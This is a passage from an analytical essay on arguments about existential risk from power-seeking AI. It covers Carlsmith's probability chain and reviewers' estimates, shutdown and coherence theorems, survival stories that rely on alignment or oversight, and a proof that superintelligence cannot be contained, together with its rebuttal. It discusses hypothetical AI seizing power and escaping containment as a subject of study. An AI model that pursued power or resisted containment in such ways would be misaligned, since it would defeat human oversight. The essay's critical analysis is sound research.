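There is some evidence that the theorems' reputation discouraged people from examining them closely. In a 2021 discussion with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky complained about people who looked up a theorem and asked whether its assumptions applied. He called this a mistake he did not know how to make people stop making, and thought they would need to do homework exercises to understand. MIRI's 2015 paper *Corrigibility* failed to find a formula for an AI that would accept shutdown. Thornley believes this was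 because coherence arguments misled the researchers into considering only agents with complete preferences. If he is right, the mistake delayed a possible solution by eight years, though the solution is one he proposed himself. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes further and suggests that the focus on perfectly consistent agents may have "set the field back a bit".

The theorem's explicit conditions still made Thornley's objection possible. Completeness is one of four short conditions, and by checking the argument against them he could identify it as the one the money pumps had failed to establish. Readers of Omohundro's version could not do this, because it left the condition out. The recent theorems about shutdown drew criticism much faster. Krakovna and Kramar published theirs in 2023 and Thornley his in 2024, both with their assumptions set out, and Thorstad had identified the doubtful ones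 by June 2026. So the delay in criticising the coherence theorems was probably due more to how people summarised them than to the theorems themselves, although two cases are limited evidence.

The four conditions helped less with Shah's objection, because he disputed none of them. He asked what the outcomes in the theorem stand for, which the mathematics leaves open. Looking back at his post a year later, he was somewhat sad that it was still important. He had thought the point was obvious once stated, but he did not think the AI safety community believed it yet.

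## Multiplying probabilities to estimate the risk

Theorems about power-seeking and coherence, and arguments that count possible goals, don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate this probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he released in April 2021 while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He split the argument into six premises, assigned each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. People disagree about whether such numbers make an argument easier to examine or make guesses look more precise than they are.

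### Six premises and their product

The premises are about what Carlsmith called APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and the model is accurate enough to represent what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith's premises, with his probabilities, are that by 2070:

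1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65 per cent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways that together cause, say, more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
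5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95 per cent).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1 per cent. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent but didn't change the figures for the premises. Adding only 7 percentage points to each figure, with a cap of 100 per cent, would nearly double the product, to about 10 per cent.

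Adding 10 points to every figure gives 12.7 per cent, and subtracting 10 points gives 1.6 per cent. Few people could defend a 10-point difference on any single premise, but if two people differ from Carlsmith by that much on every premise, in opposite directions, one total is eight times the other. The total is most sensitive to the two premises at 40 per cent. Adding 10 points to one of them raises the total by a quarter, while adding 10 points to the premise about incentives raises it by an eighth.

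When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the estimated risk ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He gave numbers mainly because he thought they would communicate his view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive.

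### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and twelve of them published their own estimates. The lowest was 0.00002 per cent, from David Thorstad, who also disputes the step from useful power to catastrophe. The highest, from Nate Soares of MIRI, was more than 77 per cent, almost four million times the lowest. The median was about 3 per cent, but it deserves no special weight because the reviewers weren't a random sample of any group.

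Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares the superforecasters' median answers from May 2023 with Carlsmith's and those of two reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. All figures are percentages.

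| Premise | Carlsmith | Wallace | Engineer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 2. Incentives | 80 | 80 | 50 | 90 |
| 3. Harder to build safely | 40 | 30 | 80 | 58 |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 95 | 10 | 25 |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40 | 75 | 90 | 5 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95 | none given | 70 | 40 |
| Overall | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

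Wallace and the engineer both arrived at about 2 per cent, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but thought they would be very dangerous if someone did. The engineer thought such systems would almost certainly be possible, but expected early warnings and corrections to prevent serious damage. If somebody proved that APS systems were affordable, and both kept their other figures, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17 per cent and the engineer's only from 2.3 to 2.5 per cent, a difference nobody could have predicted from their totals alone.

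The premises also show where Thorstad disagrees with Carlsmith. Thorstad put the third premise at 0.1 per cent and the fifth at 0.5 per cent. Replacing both figures with Carlsmith's 40 per cent would raise Thorstad's total by a factor of 32,000, to 0.7 per cent. One reader quoted in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* guffawed at Thorstad's total of 0.00002 per cent. Another replied that extremely low probabilities are fine in principle, because anyone who considers millions of possibilities has to give most of them one, but also found some of the numbers ridiculous. Anyone who also finds them ridiculous now has to say what is wrong with 0.1 or 0.5 per cent, which is easier to argue about than the total.

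Two people can give a premise the same probability but interpret the premise differently. Carlsmith wrote that his premises were not precise enough for a prediction market and that people who seemed to disagree about one might be thinking of different claims. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, based on two definitions of "strategic awareness", the condition that a system understands what power could do for it. Carlsmith averaged the two sets, so the resulting figure isn't the forecaster's answer under either definition.

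The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. He moved his estimates only somewhat towards theirs, partly because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and partly because he regarded the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasters have no special skill. Disagreement over that premise explains little of the gap. Even if the superforecasters' figure for it rose from 40 to 95 per cent, the product of their medians would still be only half of 1 per cent.

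### Why a long chain may give too low a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to a set of mistakes that make an event seem less likely when someone splits it into steps. He illustrated it with the forecaster Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's description, which comes down to three complaints:

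- People multiply probabilities that are not truly conditional. When they reach the fifth step, they do not imagine a world in which the first four have already happened, or they imagine it but don't change their view of the fifth step enough.
- They treat steps as necessary when there are other ways to reach the same outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent. With enough steps, middling answers drive any product towards zero, so a sceptic has a reason to list more of them.

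An invented example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose that AI developers are equally likely to be careless or careful, and that four things have to go wrong for a disaster to happen. Each has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong if the developers are careless, and a 10 per cent chance if they are careful. A forecaster who considers each thing separately gives it a 50 per cent chance, and the product is about 6 per cent. But the true probability is half of 0.9⁴ plus half of 0.1⁴, which is about 33 per cent. Once the first thing has gone wrong, the developers are probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 82 per cent. If that goes wrong too, the chance of the third is about 90 per cent, as is the chance of the fourth after the third. A forecaster who knows this but raises each estimate only half as far as necessary gets 16 per cent, which is less than half the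 right answer.

Carlsmith's figures are meant to be conditional, so he did not make the simple version of this mistake, but he accepted that he might have made the subtler one. He also accepted that his conclusion could be true even if some of his premises were false. For example, someone without any strong incentive might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. His own figures therefore imply that the total risk of this kind is at least 5 per cent.

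Soares used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which has three premises instead of six. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave the premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He thought this was slightly too low, probably because he had not corrected properly for the multiple-stage fallacy and because some catastrophes would not meet all three premises. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was also worried about the fallacy, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44 per cent but put the overall risk at 65 per cent.

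Carlsmith's own figures for the shorter version were 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. This agreement is only weak evidence that the number of steps did not affect his answer, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent. He said the exercise did little to remove such biases. A better test would give each version to people who had not seen the other.

The superforecasters' median overall estimate was 1 per cent, but the product of their medians for the six premises is only about 0.2 per cent. Good Judgment had asked them whether multiplying gave a different answer from estimating the total directly, and some may have corrected for any difference. A gap of this size isn't necessarily evidence of the fallacy, because it can appear even when every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people consider two steps, and one answers 90 and 20 per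 cent, another 20 and 90, and the third 20 and 20. Their totals are 18, 18 and 4 per cent, so the median total is 18 per cent. The median for each step is 20 per cent, and the product of those medians is 4 per cent, so combining the answers this way lowers the figure by more than three-quarters.

### In defence of splitting the estimate

Kaufman had a personal interest in the matter. He had estimated the probability that cryonics, the freezing of people after death for later revival, would work, and Yudkowsky had called his estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had explained in a footnote that his probabilities were conditional. He also said that he knew of no other likely route to revival and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He granted that people find it hard to imagine several surprising things having happened and to revise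 their beliefs far enough, and he thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

He still considered the method a good one. Businesses use it to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, by estimating how many will get through each stage. According to Kaufman, these estimates do much better than a single guess at the total. But businesses can count how many people got through each stage last month and correct their figures. Nobody can do that with the stages of an AI catastrophe, so the comparison supports the method only where forecasters get such feedback.

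In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith gave a defence that does not depend on feedback. He argued that people who don't break a claim into parts may fail to notice how many things it requires. "AI takes over the world" sounds like one event, and someone may give it 30 per cent without asking whether anyone would deploy such a system or whether people would fail to stop it after the first trillion dollars of damage. If all of those things must happen, a low product is the right answer. And even if multiplying probabilities is biased, a direct guess may be at least as biased. The sensible response to Yudkowsky is therefore to estimate the total both ways and investigate any difference, which is roughly what Good Judgment's question asked forecasters to do.

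### Starting from survival

The framing matters because multiplying middling probabilities makes whichever outcome needs a long chain of steps look unlikely. If someone lists six steps that must all happen for catastrophe to occur, and gives each 50 per cent, the risk is 1.6 per cent. If they instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and give each 50 per cent, the risk is 98.4 per cent. The two estimates cannot both be right, even though each of the twelve probabilities might seem reasonable by itself.

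Soares thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, similarly complained that Carlsmith's framing focused on avoiding a catastrophe rather than on reaching a situation in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Escaping one dangerous system does not achieve that if many other developers are building their own. Carlsmith's chain stops at 2070, so a world that had merely been lucky until then would count as a success.

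The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne also started from survival, in *AI Survival Stories*, though they built their argument differently. They began with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these, and they found four main ways to do so:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
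- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying it.

Humanity survives if any one of the four stories succeeds, so the probability of destruction is the product of four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier failures. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding when the others have failed, the risk is about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent it is 0.16 per cent, and at 20 per cent it is 41 per cent. Cappelen and his colleagues argued that every story faces serious challenges, and that these are structurally independent, so an optimist about all four has to answer four sets of objections. Although the list consists of ways to survive, destruction still requires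 all four to fail, so middling probabilities give a fairly low risk, and it is the arguments against each story that raise it.

Their results are also hard to compare with Carlsmith's because the questions differ. They considered the next few thousand years, and they counted near-extinction and the loss of human control over humanity's future as destruction. Someone could consistently answer 5 per cent to Carlsmith's question and 50 per cent to theirs.

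In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc of Arb Research replied to objections to the alignment story and argued that they gave no strong reason to be less confident in it. One objection was that companies will build AI workers to promote some people's interests over others', which will bring the systems into conflict with humans. Svarc pointed out that nation-states also have long-term goals and favour some people over others, but this alone is not a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. One would also want to know how the conflict leads to destruction, for example through nuclear weapons and the psychology of those who control them. States are made up of people and need them, whereas an AI system might not need people, but the argument would have to include this difference as a further premise.

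Another objection relied on instrumental convergence. Svarc answered that even if AI systems pursue power, this does not show how much they will pursue or what they will give up for it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he is always better off with more. Svarc argued that to challenge the alignment story, Cappelen and his colleagues would have to defend the much stronger claim that for a wide range of goals, a system does best by pursuing power even if this destroys humanity.

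They had also cited evidence that the usual method of training AI systems on human ratings will not produce the right goals. One source was a paper on systems that learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. In one of its examples, a model asked an unnecessary question before working out a sum. As Svarc noted, the researchers had designed many of their examples to show the problem, and wrote that these gave little information about how often it occurs in practice. The other source was a list of failures collected by DeepMind, half of which predated this training method.

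If these replies raised someone's confidence in alignment from 20 to 60 per cent, their estimate of the risk would halve, whatever they thought about the other three stories. Svarc offered no figure, and he called all claims about the motives of future AI speculative. He showed that the pessimists' reasons were weak, which is not in itself a reason to expect success. But he could show this without discussing plateaus or oversight, because the four stories were separate.

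A long list of routes to disaster can mislead too, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 1 per cent chance, the total risk is 9.6 per cent. Someone reluctant to go as low as 1 per cent might give each route 5 per cent, which raises the total to 40 per cent. So a critic who replaces Carlsmith's chain with a list of alternative routes needs to estimate small probabilities as carefully as Carlsmith estimated middling ones.

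### The chance that the argument is flawed

All these products assume that the argument itself is a good guide to the risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for including the chance that it is not. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument has no serious flaw in its theory, its model or its calculations. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

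Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that an argument is sound, and estimates the risk at 5 per cent if it is and 20 per cent if it is not. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4, or 11 per cent. More than two-thirds of this comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If the 20 per cent estimate were 0.5 per cent instead, the total would be 3.2 per cent, so doubt about an argument can raise or lower an estimate.

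The formula matters most when an argument leads to a tiny probability. Ord and his colleagues applied it to calculations of the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002 per cent is also tiny. If there is a 1 per cent chance that his reasoning has a serious flaw, and the risk in that case is 5 per cent, the possibility of a flaw contributes 0.05 per cent, which is 2,500 times his estimate. To keep the total close to his estimate, he would have to be almost certain of his reasoning or think that the risk is tiny even if the reasoning fails.

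The weakness of the formula is that it requires a value for P(X | not A), which by definition cannot come from the argument. The 20 per cent in the example has no steps behind it that anyone could check. Using the formula also risks counting the same doubt twice. Carlsmith reported a general sense that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out to be wrong, and noted that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who were already worried about it. He wrote that he had tried, hazily, to include both considerations in his figures for the premises. To avoid double counting when applying the formula to his 5 per cent, readers would need to know how much of their own doubt it already includes, which Carlsmith could not have told them.

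### Whether the numbers should inform policy

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not rely on estimates like these. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways to arrive at a probability. Insurers count similar past cases. Astronomers use well-tested physics to calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. When neither method is possible, people can only ask forecasters for their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that only judgement is available for human extinction from AI, because there are no similar past cases and no well-tested theory, and that nobody can check whether forecasters are any good at judging such rare events.

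Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters, another gives 0.1 per cent, and none of the disasters happens. This result had a 37 per cent chance if the first forecaster's estimates were right, and a 90 per cent chance if the second's were. Even a hundred questions therefore provide only weak evidence about which forecaster is better, though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Forecasters with a good record on elections or oil prices, where events are common enough to check, may not be as good at estimating the risk of rare disasters.

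Debate does not seem to settle the matter either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the chance of extinction after they were supposed to have debated it. But one participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters, said that there was barely any debate in their subgroup and that much less effort went into the estimates than people assumed. This makes the tournament weaker evidence that debate cannot resolve such disagreements, and it makes the estimates less reliable.

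Narayanan and Kapoor favoured policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, and opposed severe restrictions on AI development that only a high estimate could justify. One could reply that this advice also depends on a view of the probability. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that people's actions often express a bet about the future, even if they make no explicit forecast. Someone who rejects a restriction because of its drawbacks is betting that they outweigh the risk it would remove.

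How precise the estimate has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a restriction would halve the risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the restriction. The restriction is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2 per cent. Ten of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gave estimates above that threshold, so their huge disagreement would hardly matter. If the catastrophe were only 20 times as bad, the threshold would be 10 per cent and four of the twelve estimates would exceed it, so the unreliability of the numbers would be a serious problem. Even when most forecasters are on the same side of a threshold, they may share a mistake, and this reply doesn't answer that part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

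The AMTAIR project automates the work of an earlier project, MTAIR, whose researchers turned written arguments into probability models by hand and included Carlsmith's argument in one of them. Both projects use networks in which each claim is a node and an arrow runs from one claim to another whose probability depends on it. *Discussion*, a chapter of the thesis on AMTAIR, makes four points in reply to the charge of false precision. First, the models can use a range instead of a single figure. Second, every result is conditional on stated assumptions, so a figure of 5 per cent means 5 per cent given Carlsmith's assumptions. Third, sensitivity analysis can identify the probabilities that matter, and for some decisions it is enough to know whether a figure is closer to 0.1 or 0.9. Fourth, experts who say "highly likely" are already using probabilities, but in a form that no one can examine.

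The networks can also handle the example of careless and careful developers. The modeller adds the developers' attitude as a node with arrows to all four steps, which raises the estimate from 6 to 33 per cent. This works if the modeller has thought of the hidden cause and can estimate how strongly it affects each step.

The point about ranges is less convincing. A range of 30 to 50 per cent for one of Carlsmith's premises is as much a guess as 40 per cent, and if the guesses for different premises are independent and keep the same averages, the product still averages 5.1 per cent. A range shows that the author is unsure, but it doesn't make the central figure better founded. The chapter reports that early results suggest formal models outperform intuitive reasoning about complex risks, but it describes empirical validation as future work. Until that work is done, AMTAIR's advantage is that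 people can inspect its models, which isn't evidence that the models predict accurately.

People who quote a result also tend to leave out its conditions, and they can get the numbers wrong. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, an earlier chapter of the same thesis, attributes six premises to Carlsmith with probabilities of 80, 95, 40, 65, 50 and 65 per cent. These are not the figures in his report, and several of the premises differ too. The chapter gives the product as 5 per cent, which is Carlsmith's total, but the six numbers it lists multiply to 6.4 per cent. Because the total looks correct, a reader could easily miss the error. Multiplying the numbers would reveal that something was wrong, but the reader would need Carlsmith's report to find out what.

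## Whether mathematics makes readers more trusting

Critics of formalisation predict that adding mathematics to an argument makes it more convincing to readers who cannot assess the mathematics. Several experiments are relevant, but they used research abstracts and descriptions of drugs, not arguments about AI risk.

### An irrelevant equation

The most direct test is Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012). Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that people in his new field were too much in awe of mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All reported having a postgraduate degree (88 per cent a master's, the rest a PhD). Each read two real abstracts, one about food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one about how a criminal record affects job-seekers, and rated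 the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, that presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation. He had adapted the equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract. For each participant, he subtracted the rating of the abstract without the equation from the rating of the one with it. Half of the participants saw the equation in one abstract and half saw it in the other, so a general preference for one topic would cancel out.

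| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other fields, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 23.3 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 84 | 6.6 | 21.2 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 16.0 |
| Mathematics, science and technology | 69 | −1.3 | 19.2 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 21.0 |

The equation raised ratings among people from the humanities and social sciences, but the increase was much smaller than the variation between individual ratings. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 62 per cent of this group would have preferred the abstract with the equation, compared with 50 per cent if it had no effect. The equation did not raise the average rating among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, although the figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 3. The medical group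 was too small to support any conclusion.

The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suggested that people without mathematical training cannot evaluate meaningless mathematics, but he noted that he had not tested this and that another difference between the fields might explain the result.

Another limitation of the experiment is that the extra sentence not only contained an equation but also claimed that the researchers had developed a model. Someone who skipped the symbols could reasonably have concluded that the researchers had done more work. To separate the two effects, Eriksson would have needed a third version that mentioned a model without giving an equation. This is also a single experiment, and no one seems to have replicated it directly.

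A study by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), which Eriksson summarised, had a similar design and result. They gave people explanations of psychological phenomena, some of which included irrelevant information about the brain. Non-experts found the explanations that included it more satisfying, while experts in neuroscience found them no more satisfying, or even less so.

Eriksson's participants had to rate both abstracts, but most readers can stop reading. Plus' *The nonsense maths effect* (2013) reports that an editor once told Stephen Hawking that every equation in a book would halve its sales. Equations could put off many readers and still impress those who remain. A formalised argument about AI risk would then have fewer potential critics, and its remaining readers would be more trusting. An experiment in which everyone has to finish reading cannot detect the loss of critics.

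### Charts in descriptions of drugs

In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University reported larger effects in "Blinded with science". About 60 people read a description of a drug for the common cold, and some of them also saw a bar chart of two figures that were already in the text. According to a press release on Newswise, 96.6 per cent of the people who saw the chart believed in the drug, compared with 68 per cent of the others. In a second experiment, with 56 students, the chart still increased belief even though the version without it repeated the two figures in an extra sentence. In a third, adding the drug's chemical formula had a similar effect. Tal joked in Discover's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* that anyone who only wanted to convince people should "use more graphs", but he advised communicators to be careful.

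In *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), Dragicevic and Jansen suspected a more innocent explanation, that the chart had helped people understand how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking the students, about half an hour later, to recall the percentage by which the drug reduced illness. But people can remember a number without understanding it, and the test was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit from the chart.

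Dragicevic and Jansen therefore repeated the chart experiments with a better test. They asked people to imagine 20 patients who would all have caught a cold without the drug, and to estimate how many would still catch one with it. If the drug cut illness from 87 to 47 per cent, for example, the best answer was 11. In the table, an error ratio below 1 means people who saw the chart made smaller errors than those who did not.

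| Experiment | People | Effect of the chart on belief in the drug | Error ratio (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | No evidence of an increase | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 2 | 164 | No evidence of an increase | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3 | 176 | No evidence of an increase | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| 4 | 160 | Decrease | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

In the first experiment, 87 per cent of people who saw the chart thought the drug reduced illness, compared with 90 per cent of people who did not see it. The fourth experiment used Americans from Mechanical Turk, as Tal and Wansink's first had, but the chart made them more sceptical. From all four experiments, Dragicevic and Jansen concluded that the chart probably improved understanding slightly and very probably did not make people more likely to believe in the drug. They could not explain why their results differed from Tal and Wansink's.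 They did not repeat Tal and Wansink's experiment with the chemical formula, which of their three experiments is the closest to adding mathematics.

Wansink's other work gives further reason for doubt. By early 2018, journals had retracted several of his papers, and a BuzzFeed investigation had described how he manipulated data to get results that would attract the media. The statistician Gelman (2017) wrote that Wansink had published hundreds of errors. Tal defended "Blinded with science" in Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018), saying that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself, and that another researcher had analysed one of the datasets and found the same results. The paper had not been retracted by then. But reanalysing old data cannot show whether the effect would appear in new participants, and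 it did not appear in Dragicevic and Jansen's experiments.

The replications also suggest a problem with testing formal arguments by measuring only belief. If symbols make readers more confident, such an experiment cannot show whether the symbols impressed readers or helped them follow the argument.

### A proof about containing superintelligence

The reception of an actual proof about AI provides less controlled evidence. In January 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that "total containment" of a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input or run forever.

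Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve this problem in every case. If one existed, someone could write a program called Contrary that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. So when Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if the procedure's answer is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it will run forever. The procedure is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

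Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that always finishes and correctly answers whether running any program R on any input D would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then runs a routine called HarmHumans.
3. T cannot harm anyone, because it is isolated from the outside world. So HaltHarm harms humans if T stops, and does not if T runs forever.
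4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer is yes if T stops and no if it doesn't.
5. T and I could be any program and input, so Harm would solve the halting problem. This is impossible, so there is no such procedure as Harm.

For example, T could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. HaltHarm would then harm humans only if the conjecture were false, so Harm would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether HaltHarm is safe.

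The derivation is valid, and its main idea goes back to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, whose researchers work on the danger that the proof is about, pointed this out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether programs have a given property, provided that the property concerns what a program computes and that some programs have it while others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues described the theorem too broadly, as covering any property that only some programs have. Having fewer than 100 lines is such a property, but anyone can check it by counting.

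### Why a particular system might still be containable

The proof shows that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program, but someone who wants to contain an AI system needs an answer for only one program. CSER gave the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which anyone can see is harmless. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers already prove that some complicated programs, including an operating system, meet their specifications.

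Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assumed that a superintelligence could simulate any program on any input, and that its programming language would contain at least one operation that harms humans. They reasoned that predicting its behaviour would then be as hard as predicting that of every program. But a system that can run any program need not do so. They quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber can carry out any computation. CSER replied that nobody thinks this makes people unpredictable in principle, because people choose what to compute for a purpose. Designers could also build an AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

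The conclusion also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues required a control strategy that blocks a program when there is reason to predict harm and allows it otherwise. A more cautious guard could run a program only if it finds a proof within an hour that the program is harmless, and block everything else. This guard would never let a harmful program through, but it would block many harmless ones, so it would not meet the definition and the theorem does not rule it out. Such a guard is hard to build because its designers would need a precise definition of harm. The proof avoids this difficulty by treating harm as a single routine called HarmHumans.

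The halting problem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A computer with *b* bits of memory and a fixed input has at most 2^*b* possible states, so after that many steps it must have either stopped or begun to repeat itself. In principle, one could run it that long to find out whether it halts. With only 300 bits, however, there are about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Predicting a real system can therefore be infeasible in practice, but the theorem does not show which systems this applies to.

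CSER's reply also has limits. It shows that the proof does not rule out containment, but it does not show that anyone knows how to contain a superintelligence. CSER recommended writing programs so that they are easier to verify, but most of a neural network's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that developers write. CSER acknowledged that complex programs could have unintended consequences and called this a great potential source of risk.

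### From the paper to the headlines

Alfonseca and colleagues qualified their result. They wrote that it means no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem, and that in the best case people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They noted that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. They thought it was not obvious whether the same "practical safety" would extend to superintelligence, and added that computability theory could not answer this.

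Some of these qualifications were missing from the preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). Its abstract described "such containment" as impossible in principle, where the published version has "total containment", and the preprint had no paragraph on error rates after the result. Both versions have the same unqualified title.

The publicity left out most of the caution. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, said the researchers had used "theoretical calculations" to show that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". It explained only near the end that no single algorithm could determine whether an AI would cause harm. ScienceAlert's headline was "Calculations Show It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI", according to Mind Matters'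 *Researchers* (2021). The Next Web's headline, *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021), was more careful because it was at least about algorithms.

ScienceAlert also explained the result wrongly. According to its article, controlling a superintelligence would require simulating it, and people could not build the simulation because they could not comprehend the system. But the proof does not depend on comprehension, and anyone can understand both steps of HaltHarm. A reader of the article would find a plausible argument in prose and think mathematicians had proved it.

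Alfonseca was more modest in an interview with Yuan (2021), saying that humanity might never build even human-level AI, in which case the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise".

The coverage clearly illustrates what Pfleiderer described, a result losing its conditions as people repeat it, and resembles the headlines about Gödel and God. It is weaker evidence that the mathematics caused the exaggeration. The press release and two of the news outlets mentioned calculations prominently, even though the proof contains none in the ordinary sense, which suggests that their writers expected the word to impress readers. But journalists also exaggerate research without mathematics, and Alfonseca and colleagues chose their paper's title. Nobody published the same claim without a proof, so we cannot tell how much attention that version would have attracted.

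### Expert readers and long arguments

Eriksson's results probably apply best to people who read only a summary of a formal argument and have little mathematical training. Many journalists and officials are in this position when they read about AI risk. Even for them, the results do not establish what the critics claim, because Eriksson asked about the quality of the research, and someone can think a study is good without believing its conclusion.

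People with technical degrees were not impressed by the equation in Eriksson's experiment, but it had nothing to do with the abstract, and a reader with some training could notice this. The theorems about power-seeking and coherence, by contrast, are correct and relevant. Their weak points are mostly in the bridge principles, and someone can be good at checking proofs without being good at judging whether a model resembles a real AI system. An expert who has worked through a difficult proof and found no mistake might even trust the conclusion more than they should. Eriksson's experiment does not show how often this happens.

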